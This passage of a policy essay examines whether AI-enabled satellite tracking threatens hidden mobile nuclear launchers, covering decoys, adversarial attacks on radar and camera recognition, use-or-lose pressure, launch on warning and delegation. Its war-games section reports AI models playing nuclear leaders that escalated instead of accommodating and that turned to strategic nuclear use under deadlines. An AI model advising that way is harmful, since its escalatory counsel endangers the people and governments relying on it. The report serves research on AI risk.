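| More launchers | The strike | The attacker needs more weapons, and more launchers survive | Buy more weapons |

Some of these methods undermine each other. Signals-intelligence satellites can locate a jammer by its transmissions, so parking one beside a silent launcher would reveal the launcher. Frequent movement makes a launcher's location harder to predict, but it also exposes the launcher while it is on the road.

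A state can also disguise the launcher itself. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to build an ICBM and its launcher into a vehicle that looked exactly like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an observer could not have picked it out from the hundreds of thousands of trucks on Soviet roads. If there were about a million other vehicles for each launcher, software that mistook only 0.01% of them for launchers would produce about 100 false targets for every real one. Disguise therefore suits Pakistan's crowded roads much better than North Korea's empty ones.

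An attacker could send a missile new coordinates in flight, but the defender might interfere with those messages and perhaps even divert the warhead. Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch because of this worry. Without updates, the attacker has to cover everywhere the launcher could have gone. They estimate this would take several to a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads.

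### Fifty launchers and 150 decoys

Suppose a state has 50 launchers and adds 150 decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from real ones. The attacker must strike 200 targets instead of 50. If better sensors let the attacker identify 80% of the decoys, 30 remain and the attacker has 80 targets. In general, the number of targets is L + D(1 − r), where L is the number of launchers, D is the number of decoys and r is the share of decoys the attacker identifies.

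| Case | Targets to strike | Average launchers surviving, if each strike works 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 50 | 2.5 |
| 150 decoys, none rejected | 200 | 2.5 |
| 80% of decoys rejected | 80 | 2.5 |
| 80% of decoys and 5% of launchers rejected | about 78 | 4.9 |
| 80% of decoys and 10% of launchers rejected | 75 | 7.3 |

An attacker that filters sensor data strictly enough to reject most decoys will probably reject some real launchers as well. The defender can make this mistake more likely by disguising a few real launchers as crude decoys.

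Decoys help most when the attacker is short of weapons. At a dozen nuclear warheads per target, destroying 200 targets (50 real and 150 decoys) would take 2,400 warheads, well above the 1,632 that Li counted on American submarines. If sensors rejected 80% of the decoys, 80 targets would remain, and destroying them would take 960 warheads. The defender would then need 750 decoys to get back to 200 targets.

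Public figures for the cost of searching are much better than those for the cost of hiding. Fetter and Sankaran say that 88 large radar satellites, like those in the 2007 Congressional Budget Office study, could keep a place in view 75% of the time at a resolution of one metre. The same coverage at a tenth of a metre, which would be far better for exposing a crude decoy, would take 300 satellites. At about $1 billion for each additional satellite, the two fleets would cost roughly $88 billion and $300 billion. Fetter and Sankaran also judge that a hiding state could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one fairly cheaply, and that generative AI could make the false messages hard to distinguish from real ones, but they give no price.

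Whether decoy vehicles are worth buying depends partly on how many of them the attacker's sensors can reject. At made-up prices of $1 million for a convincing decoy and $2 million for a conventional missile, 150 decoys cost the defender $150 million and force the attacker to spend another $300 million on missiles. If the sensors reject 80% of the decoys, the attacker spends only $60 million more, and the decoys are a bad buy unless the defender also counts what the attacker spent on the sensors.

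Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could turn such comparisons decisively in the attacker's favour by the mid-2030s. Much of the price of military hardware comes from engineering, testing and paperwork. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. If AI did most of the engineering, testing and paperwork, the leading country could afford fleets of radar satellites, while its rivals would struggle to build countermeasures fast enough.

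The argument is plausible for satellites, but it assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. Even a state well behind in AI could use it to design decoys and plan movements, and North Korea already has the labour and machinery to dig tunnels. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects satellites and AI to find most dispersed launchers but accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys "relatively quickly".

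Decoys can also get people killed. An attack on a decoy near a village hits the village too, and in a nuclear attack every convincing decoy adds an explosion. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026) discusses when the deceiving side becomes legally responsible for civilian deaths it could have foreseen. The law on this is unclear, and the answer depends heavily on the facts of each case.

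### Geist's case for deception

*Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), by the RAND researcher Geist, is the main source of the idea that AI may strengthen deception as much as detection. Geist starts with past predictions that failed. In 1996, for example, the head of the US Air Force predicted that within about 30 years it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on Earth. The hunt for Iran's launchers in 2026 fell far short of that.

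*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, gives two reasons why Geist thinks more sensors and faster computers won't fix this. One is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies lie. Software needs a theory of which reports to discount, and more reports can't supply it because they may also be false. If the theory is wrong, the software may become more confident in the wrong answer.

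Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many arrangements of an enemy's forces may fit the same data. More data rules out some of them but also adds to the calculation. For example, if ten similar trucks appear in one image and ten in the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them. A third image with ten trucks raises the number to about 13 trillion. Computers can find the best match between two images efficiently, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more.

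Lin, who admires the book, points out two ways around this. The mathematical result concerns the worst case, and a real battlefield may be much easier. Computers can also find approximate answers with far less work. Roads and the limits on a truck's speed help, because a truck that was 100 km away five minutes ago can't be the one in the picture. The complexity argument therefore seems weak for ten ICBM launchers on North Korea's few roads. It is stronger for a whole fleet among thousands of trucks, where the defender can create hard cases. Approximate answers are also less useful for a disarming strike, since a nearly right answer may leave two launchers intact.

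Geist's more persuasive argument is that AI would be most useful to the defender because of what each side knows. The defender knows its own launchers, routes and procedures, so it can simulate an attack and test which countermeasures work. The attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures will be. Lin adds that earlier targets adapted too. When radar exposed bombers, for example, their crews flew low and used jammers.

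Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, call software that plans such deception a "fog of war machine". One technique they describe trains two neural networks against each other, so that one gets better at producing fake examples and the other at detecting them. This could produce false radar or radio signatures, many of which the software would combine with decoys and real vehicles. Giving the attacker data that makes no sense may be enough to stop a strike, even if the attacker doesn't come to believe a particular falsehood. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani, a former White House technology official, raised the related question of whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty.

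Armed forces are taking the idea seriously. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report that Geist worked on with Burdette (2026), encourages American forces to use AI for deception. Neither source shows that a fog of war machine would work against the best spy satellites.

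Better deception would help attackers as well as the side that is hiding. The American bombers that struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 used deception to conceal when and where they would attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025). Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery" world in which neither side can judge the balance between them.

### Fooling the software

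An adversarial example is an image altered to change the score that a neural network gives it. The method has worked hundreds of times in the laboratory, but it has so far proved less useful to launcher crews than those results suggest, because a crew can change only what the sensor records, not the image inside an opponent's computer.

Much of the work on fooling radar recognition is still done on digital images. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps a finished radar image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the network misidentifies the target. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, criticise earlier radar attacks for ignoring what is physically possible. They designed their own attack to resemble the effect of electronic jamming, but they claim only "strong potential" for real-world use.

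*SAIPAS* (2025) simulates metal reflectors placed around a target to mislead the network when the radar's viewing angle isn't known in advance. Four reflectors fooled one network 69.1% of the time. This was a white-box test, meaning that the designers had full access to the network, which a hiding state would not have. Even at that success rate, if the radar's looks were independent, a vehicle would fool the network five times in a row only about 16% of the time.

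Physical tests exist for ordinary cameras, mostly with small models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested camouflage patterns in a driving simulator and then on 1:24 scale model cars about 20 cm long. The simulator's camera looked down at 60 degrees at most, so the test did not cover the view from directly overhead. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes placing an 18-cm printed car in front of real scenes projected onto a whiteboard. All of the few camouflaged samples escaped the detector, but some still scored close to 0.55, so a searcher willing to accept more false alarms could perhaps have caught them by lowering the threshold.

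A pattern enlarged to fit a real truck must also work despite mud, shadows and faded paint. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) starts from that limit in studying markings for vehicles seen from above.

*Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) describes a cruder test, retold from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. A squad of US Marines took a day to work out how to approach a system that detected humans, and succeeded by hiding under a box or behind a tree, which required no calculation. But a person watching the same video would probably have wondered why a box was moving, and in a launcher hunt an analyst may well check the important images.

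Defences against these tricks have a poor record. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2020 study that defeated 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. A network trained on one kind of distortion can handle that kind better than people do but may still fail on another. Fetter and Sankaran also report that no one has found an attack that works against every defence. This is a problem for a launcher crew, which can't test its camouflage on the adversary's network and so won't know before a strike whether it works.

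### What favours the searchers

Fooling several kinds of sensor at once is much harder than fooling one. A plywood truck may look right in a photograph, but a convincing decoy also needs the radar echo of a heavy steel vehicle, the heat of an engine and the radio traffic of a missile unit. Suppose a decoy has a 60% chance of passing each of three independent tests. Only about 22% of decoys would pass all three, so three mediocre sensors together would reject nearly 80%, as in the earlier example. But the attacker would also miss some real launchers. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of them, and one rejection is enough to rule a vehicle out, about seven of the 50 would escape.

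A mobile launcher weighs tens of tonnes, so it leaves ruts in soft ground and tracks in snow. Two radar images taken from nearly the same orbit can reveal disturbed soil that a camera would miss. The launcher's guards also need food, fuel and somewhere to sleep. Radio silence and netting hide the launcher, but analysts who see fresh tracks and a new checkpoint on a remote forest road have reason to look more closely.

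Satellite operators also keep their old images, and AI makes them easier to search again. Old images may show workers digging a tunnel that is now hard to see. Once an analyst identifies one hidden base, software can search years of images for others built the same way. Decoys that stay in one place are especially exposed. If each daily look had an independent 10% chance of revealing a decoy, a month of looks would expose about 96% of decoys. The real figure would be lower, because a decoy good enough to pass one look will often pass the next for the same reason.

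Geist's claim that the defender knows more is therefore only half right, since it holds for the defender's own forces but not for the attacker's sensors. North Korea and Pakistan can obtain commercial images to see how their bases look from above, but they can't obtain classified radar images or intercepted messages. If they built a simulator on wrong guesses about American sensors, they would choose the wrong countermeasures. They would also get no sign that a search had found their forces. The Soviet navy learned of such a weakness only after years of being followed, and a state with fewer spies might never learn of one.

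Many specialists think these advantages will prove decisive. Lin quotes the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, who says that widespread sensors and big-data analysis could let an adversary "reliably detect" retaliatory forces, including mobile missiles. Wermeling (2026) writes in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* that the survival of even the United States' new Army and Marine Corps launchers in the region is in question, and thinks that countering Chinese surveillance may prove crucial.

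The outcome probably depends on how much each side has prepared. A disarming strike needs a complete count of the missiles, and a well-run force with many tunnels and hide sites unfamiliar to the attacker can make that very hard to get. Buying a few decoys while keeping old routines may make a government feel safer without making its missiles harder to find.

### Hiding and control

Hiding also makes a nuclear force harder for its own government to run. Pimpale notes that missile silos react fastest and have the communications hardest to disrupt. Buried cables can permanently connect a silo to headquarters, but a launcher hidden in unfamiliar woods may have only a radio.

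A crew can receive a launch order without transmitting, but if it stays silent, headquarters doesn't know whether it heard the order, whether its missile works or whether the launcher still exists. If 50 crews each reported every four hours, they would make 300 transmissions a day, and an attacker able to locate 1% of them would get three launcher positions a day. Reporting once a day would cut this to one position every two days, but headquarters might then take almost 24 hours to notice that a launcher was missing. Commanders could authorize crews in advance to launch, but would then have less control over when the weapons are used.

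Satellite communications could ease the problem for a state that owns them. Fetter and Sankaran think that large constellations such as Starlink, whose satellites pass messages to each other by laser, would be very hard to knock out. A state that relied on a foreign company's satellites would have to trust that company in a nuclear crisis. Hackers could also disrupt communications. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Russian cyber-attack disabled modems on Viasat's satellite network.

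Dispersal also makes theft easier. Moving missiles from five garrisons to 50 hide sites requires ten times as many guard forces, and each is more likely to be small, tired and far from help. Because guards attract attention, a missile disguised as a commercial truck is hardest to find when it travels without a convoy, but that is also when an armed gang could most easily take it. Pakistan keeps warheads apart from launchers, which reduces the risk that anyone could steal or fire a complete weapon. Joining them in the field would give up some of that protection.

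Accidents become more likely when launchers spend more time on the road. At a hypothetical rate of one serious accident per 10,000 trips, 50 launchers that each moved once a month would average one about every 17 years. If they moved daily, there would be nearly two a year, some perhaps involving nuclear warheads. Public fear can also keep launchers off the road. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told 80,000 Hours that the United States has no road-mobile nuclear missiles because the idea of driving them around American cities was politically unacceptable.

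A government can reduce these costs by keeping its launchers in garrison and dispersing them only in a crisis. But the preparations may be visible from space. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an opponent who detects them and already believes war is imminent might strike before the launchers leave.

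## Would fear of losing the arsenal make a state act early?

A government that expects an attack on its nuclear missiles can fire first, fire as soon as it detects the attack, let its commanders fire without further orders, or make the force harder to destroy by scattering or enlarging it. Use-or-lose pressure is the incentive to fire weapons early because they may otherwise be destroyed. Its strength depends on what the government expects its opponent to do, and therefore partly on what it thinks the opponent fears.

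### The householder and the burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing.

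Schelling tried to show, in a simple game between two calculating players, that these fears would feed on each other until someone shot, but he couldn't. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Both sides also know the probability P that the other will attack even though it shouldn't, through madness or a mistake. Striking first is worth 0.5(1 − P) on average, and waiting is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P. The two are equal when P is 50%.

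If P, the chance that a side will attack, is below 50% for both sides, neither attacks out of fear, and considering the other's fears doesn't change that. If P is above 50% for even one side, the other has reason to attack, the first side knows this, and both attack at once. The general threshold is 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack and −h the value of suffering one. A tracking system that makes surprise attacks more effective raises h and so lowers the threshold. At h = 0.9, a chance of attack above 10% is enough to start a war.

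Schelling found two ways for fear to build up gradually. One is nervousness, since a frightened person is more likely to pull the trigger without deciding to. The other, which requires no panic, is setting a warning system to react to weaker evidence, so that it misses fewer bombers but mistakes more seagulls for bombers. A more sensitive setting makes sense as the danger grows, but it increases the risk of attacking by mistake, which gives the other side reason to make its own system more sensitive.

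In the game, either side could gain a great deal from a surprise attack. But North Korea could not disarm the United States by striking first, so the hope of winning would not tempt it to fire.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Schelling's players worry about a deliberate surprise attack, while the political scientist Barry Posen described how a war could turn nuclear without anyone planning it. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they "neither intend nor wish to make". Posen's book *Inadvertent Escalation* (2014 edition) examines how ordinary military operations could create this pressure by affecting the other side's nuclear forces.

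Missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads make a state more likely to act early. An Atlantic Council (2021) paper describes two ways this could happen. A state whose dual-use launchers come under conventional attack may think a disarming nuclear strike is about to follow. Or a state may use its dual-use missiles for a conventional operation, and the enemy may fire because it can't be sure they aren't nuclear. The Pentagon's 2019 report on China's forces acknowledged that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could also damage nuclear command and "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures", according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* (2020).

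Suppose one in five of North Korea's shorter-range launchers carries a nuclear warhead. If allied aircraft destroyed ten of these launchers to protect South Korean airfields, they would destroy two nuclear ones on average and have an 89% chance of destroying at least one. Leaders in Pyongyang would know they had lost nuclear launchers, even though the pilots wouldn't, and might conclude that the allies had begun to disarm them. Software that finds launchers faster would speed up these losses even if nobody had ordered a hunt for nuclear weapons.

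### What each response requires

| Response | What the state needs | Danger it answers | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Assembled weapons and a decision before the attack | Losing the weapons, or losing a conventional war | Nuclear retaliation, perhaps for an attack that was never coming |
| Launch on warning | Reliable sensors, leaders within reach and missiles ready in minutes | Losing missiles on the ground | War because of a false alarm |
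| Delegation | Crews with complete weapons and any codes they need | The death or isolation of the leaders | A mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Dispersal or expansion | Hide sites and guards, or more warheads and missiles | A strike on a few known bases | An enemy that mistakes dispersal for preparations to attack, or an arms race |

These responses can't simply replace one another. Delegating launch authority doesn't protect a launcher that a satellite has found, unless the crew fires before the bomb arrives. Dispersing launchers doesn't help much if a strike kills the only person who can order retaliation.

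For a state worried mainly about tracking, dispersing its missiles is the most direct response, and the government can reverse it, but it could raise the chance of an attack. Suppose the state faces a 10% chance of an attack that would cause 100 units of damage, for an average loss of 10. If dispersal reduced the damage to 70, it would be worth doing as long as it didn't raise the chance of attack above about 14%. Expanding the arsenal takes years, so it can help only in a future crisis.

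### When does striking first pay?

A simple model illustrates how sure a government would have to be that an attack was coming before striking first made sense. In this model, peace has a loss of 0, striking first a loss of 80 and being struck first a loss of 100. If the chance of an enemy attack is p, the expected loss from waiting is 100p, while the loss from striking first is 80 whether or not the enemy planned to attack. Striking first therefore makes sense only if p is above 80%. If a limited first use, such as one weapon against an invading army, could limit the loss to 50, the threshold would fall to 50%.

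| Situation | Loss from acting first | Loss from being struck first | Chance of attack above which acting first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full first strike, arsenal easy to find | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Full first strike, arsenal well hidden | 80 | 85 | 94% |
| Limited first use that probably works | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Limited first use that seldom works | 92 | 100 | 92% |

The second row assumes that a state with a well-hidden arsenal could still retaliate after an attack and perhaps end the war, so its loss from being struck first would be 85. Good tracking would remove that possibility and lower the threshold from 94% to 80%. With these numbers, a government would still have to be very confident that an attack was coming before acting early.

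The low threshold for limited first use depends on an optimistic assumption: a leader would have to believe that an enemy hit by a nuclear weapon would probably stop fighting. There is little evidence about whether it would. Suppose the loss is 20 if a limited strike stops the war and 100 if it fails. The average loss is 50 only if the strike stops the war 62.5% of the time. At a 10% chance of success, the average loss is 92.

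The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats the decision as a single choice, but a government can often wait an hour and decide again. A 2% chance of attack each hour adds up to 38% over a day, yet the risk in the next hour never looks high enough to justify firing. The model also takes p as fixed, although preparing to fire would make an enemy attack more likely. It also leaves out negotiation and disagreement among generals and ministers about the numbers.

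The most important omission from this calculation is that a leader who avoids nuclear war may still lose a conventional one. Suppose a leader is losing such a war and counts defeat as a loss of 70. The expected loss from waiting is then 70 + 30p, where p is the probability that the enemy attacks the arsenal, so a full first strike looks better than waiting once p exceeds 33%. A limited first use with an expected loss of 50 looks better than waiting even if the enemy has no intention of attacking the arsenal.

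### Why a weak state might hold back

A weak state that fires first invites the destruction it fears. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, an academic study of escalation, argues that unless its own existence were at stake, no state would intentionally launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent able to retaliate, because that would be "tantamount to suicide". *Threading the Needle* (2025) similarly argues that when a challenger has a strong retaliatory force, it is less rational for its target to answer a limited conventional defeat with nuclear weapons.

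On this view, a government that discovers its launchers are easy to find should become more careful. It might avoid crises, or give way in them. Geist and Lohn (2018) point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that a state suspected of being able to find its rival's weapons could extract concessions without openly threatening anyone, in which case the rival would act early by conceding.

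This is persuasive for a crisis over a border clash or a missile test. It is less persuasive for an invasion, because neither argument covers threats to the state's existence, which weaker nuclear states worry about most.

Narang's 2019 paper on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, explains why early nuclear use could make sense for a state facing invasion. Under a strategy Narang calls "asymmetric escalation", Pakistan would use short-range nuclear weapons against an advancing Indian army to stop the invasion, not to disarm India. It would keep its longer-range missiles further back to deter India from retaliating, since India would still have cities to lose. The threat of early use is meant to deter India from invading at all.

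Pakistan's threat to fire first depends on the missiles it would hold in reserve. If India could find them, the threat would be less believable, because India might respond by destroying them. That should make Pakistan more cautious about starting a nuclear exchange. But if its army were collapsing, Pakistan would have less reason to save missiles that might not last another day. Better tracking could therefore make Pakistan more reluctant to enter a war but quicker to escalate once it was fighting. Narang puts the risk of an unprovoked Indian attack at essentially zero, so most of the pressure to act early would come after a serious crisis had begun.

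### Launching on warning

Launching on warning means firing after an attack is under way but before it lands. It seems to let a government avoid both starting the war and losing its missiles. Pimpale lists it among the obstacles to a disarming strike, which an attacker must overcome either by using fast weapons or by disabling the warning system.

Launching on warning of an attack is very hard to do well. The American command system includes infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars, and fixed and mobile command posts. It has more than 150 component systems, Lalwani told 80,000 Hours. The United States also has time to respond, since a land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to reach it from Russia or China.

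A submarine-launched missile can arrive in 14 minutes. Suppose the defender needs four minutes to detect and check the attack, three to reach the leader, four for a decision and two to send the order. That leaves the crew one minute to fire. In the Chinese exercise that Li described, a crew needed 27 minutes to prepare and fire. To fire in one minute, a launcher would probably have to wait outside its tunnel with the missile already raised, which would make it much easier to find.

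Other weapons might give even less notice. A stealth bomber has no rocket flame for an infrared satellite to detect. A cruise missile flying 50 metres above the ground stays below the horizon of a radar on a 100-metre hill until it is about 70 km away. At 800 km/h, it arrives about five minutes later.

The warning may also be wrong. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was at fault. An alarm should worry a government more if it already thought an attack was likely. Suppose a system detects 95% of attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any hour. An alarm would raise the probability of an attack in that hour to 49% if leaders had put it at 1% beforehand, and to 91% if they had put it at 10%.

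Given the losses assumed in the model, launching on an alarm makes sense once leaders put the chance of an attack above 80%. An alarm would bring them to that level if they had put the chance at just over 4% beforehand. In a ten-day crisis, this system would produce two or three false alarms. A government that ignored one might launch because of an identical one days later if it had come to see an attack as more likely.

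Schelling's remedy was a force that could survive an attack. His magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argued for weapons that don't have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. Tracking could remove that reassurance. Geist and Lohn suggest that Russian worries about the survival of mobile missiles have already encouraged the country to invest again in large missiles in silos, which might have to be fired while an American attack was still on its way. They infer this from what Russia bought and what its military analysts wrote, so the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

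AI might speed up warning systems and give leaders more time to think. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sees this as a benefit but notes that engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. Operators who trusted the software too much might also fail to question a false alarm the way Petrov did.

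### The always/never dilemma

Delegating launch authority addresses a different fear, that an attack will kill the leaders or cut them off from their missiles. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off otherwise, but measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other.

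Code locks, two-person rules and separate storage of warheads help ensure that weapons are never used without authorization. They can also make the force fail safe, meaning that nobody can fire if orders stop coming. Removing these controls helps ensure that weapons can always be used when ordered, and it lets the force fail deadly, meaning that crews can still fire after losing contact. Narang distinguishes authority from ability, since a crew may have everything it needs to fire but no permission to do so.

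The choice gets harder as tracking improves. Suppose a strike has killed the leaders, so only crews with delegated power can retaliate. Suppose also that each of those crews has a one in 10,000 chance per day of firing by mistake or without permission.

| Crews able to fire on their own | Chance of a wrongful launch in a ten-day crisis | Chance that at least one survives, if the attacker destroys 90% of launchers | The same, at 95% |
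|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 41% | 23% |
| 50 | 5% | 99.5% | 92% |

A government with a well-hidden force could trust a few carefully chosen crews. If it expected to lose nearly all its launchers, it would have to trust many more crews, and the risk of a wrongful launch would be ten times as high. These risks are hypothetical, and the risk with a real crew would depend on its training, its fear and what it had heard about the war.

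Narang argues that every nuclear state at some point gives its forces the ability to fire, and that states differ mainly in when. American bomber crews and British submarine crews had that ability in peacetime. China seems to wait until very late in a war. Narang thinks North Korea and Pakistan probably keep tight control in peacetime but would loosen it early in a crisis, because they doubt that their communications would survive. North Korea was rumoured to have once relied for these communications on its mobile phone network, which an enemy would presumably jam at once.

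This hypothesis is inferred from each state's strategy because reliable data on command and control in emerging nuclear states are scarce. Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* used deduction for the same reason. If Narang is right, soldiers with little experience of handling nuclear weapons would receive them during a crisis. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that early delegation makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has formally crossed the other's red lines.

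Some governments have looked for ways to delegate launch authority only after a nuclear attack has destroyed the national leadership. The Soviet Perimeter system would reportedly have passed launch authority to field commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The commander has time to confirm this because a submarine can stay hidden for weeks. A missile launcher crew with drones overhead might have only minutes, and could easily take radio jamming as a sign that its government had been destroyed.

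A state may also want its enemies to think that retaliation is automatic. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compared automated nuclear threats with ordinary and ambiguous ones in a survey experiment about a Russian threat against NATO countries. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the work suggests that automated threats may be more credible because they leave humans less control. This gives a weak state a reason to advertise a fail-deadly system, whether or not it has built one.

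### Fear of a system that may not work

A tracking system can influence whether a state acts early even if it cannot find many launchers. Geist and Lohn based their 2018 report on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, drawn from nuclear policy, AI research and government. The report concludes that a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A system that almost works might even be more dangerous than one that does, because both sides would be unsure what it can do.

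One group of participants, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on networks that generate fake examples, expected defenders to fool any such system. A defender confident of that would feel much less pressure to act early, even if the attacker remained sure that its system worked.

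The report also describes a RAND model of an attack on a single mobile launcher. An attacker that knows the launcher's location when it fires still needs three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, if they take ten minutes to arrive. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if launched from nearby, and conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. An attacker relying on AI would therefore want to move its forces close to the launchers. The defender may well see those ships and aircraft arriving, even though it can't see the attacker's software improving. Geist and Lohn expect this to create a "use it or lose it" situation. The attacker would also feel hurried, because each opportunity to strike would last only minutes.

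In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a similar argument. They doubt that AI will let a state destroy all of a major rival's weapons, but they expect threatened states to disperse launchers, build more warheads, cut back on radio communication and delegate authority. Those steps might preserve the deterrent but make accidents and arms races more likely.

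They also point out that a country could get much better at analysing data it already collects without anyone else noticing. A rival, left with little but suspicion, might panic over a breakthrough that hadn't happened or fail to notice one that had. If it failed to notice, it would feel no pressure to fire early, so secret progress could make a crisis calmer even while making the arsenal less safe.

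Doubts about a disarming strike apply better to Russia and China than to North Korea. A strike on about ten ICBM launchers would be much less risky than one on hundreds of missiles and a fleet of submarines, and Kim Jong Un would have reason to fear that an American president might order one.

Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest while the technology is new. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it fails, and only later about as much as it deserves. In the first period, an attacker may trust its tracking system before the system is good enough. Horowitz also argues that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will be more willing to automate parts of their nuclear forces, and suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. But armed forces like to keep control of their weapons and want them to work, which should make them wary of software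 they can't properly test.

### War games

Payne's study comes closest to a direct test, but the players were AI models. Three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) acted as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. Some scenarios involved fear of a first strike, and random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one that the opponent couldn't recognise as accidental.

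Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. This goes against the idea that weakness leads to caution. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, and Payne describes it as shifting from apparent passivity to a willingness to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. A leader who expects to lose the arsenal by morning faces a similar deadline.

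There are good reasons to doubt that this predicts what Kim or a Pakistani general would do. The models played superpowers, the sample was small, and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways from those without. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The games may be better evidence of the advice such a model would give a government.

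War games with human players often start too late to test the decision to fire first. In two exercises on a war with China run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), the organisers scripted a Chinese nuclear strike at the end of the first move, then let the teams play freely for two or three turns to see how the United States would respond. China was slightly ahead in the war when it struck in one exercise and slightly behind in the other. RAND's first workshop likewise gave participants a scenario in which Pakistan had already used tactical nuclear weapons and persuaded India to withdraw.

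## How have North Korea and Pakistan responded?

North Korea and Pakistan were hiding and moving their missiles long before anyone used machine learning to look for launchers, so those habits aren't evidence that they are worried about AI. A change made after about 2017, when the Pentagon began Project Maven, would be better evidence. So would an official naming tracking as the reason for a change, or a change that makes little sense for any other purpose. North Korea's record contains a few examples of such evidence, and Pakistan's contains fewer. North Korea's fear of an attack on Kim Jong Un himself and Pakistan's fear of the Indian army better explain most of what the two states have done.

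### North Korea's 2022 nuclear law

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on when it might use nuclear weapons. *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, lists the conditions. They include a nuclear attack that has begun or is imminent, an attack on the leadership even with conventional weapons, and an attack on important strategic facilities. The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to take the initiative in one. The part most relevant to launchers, quoted in Davenport's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (2022), allows nuclear use when a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is "judged to be on the horizon".

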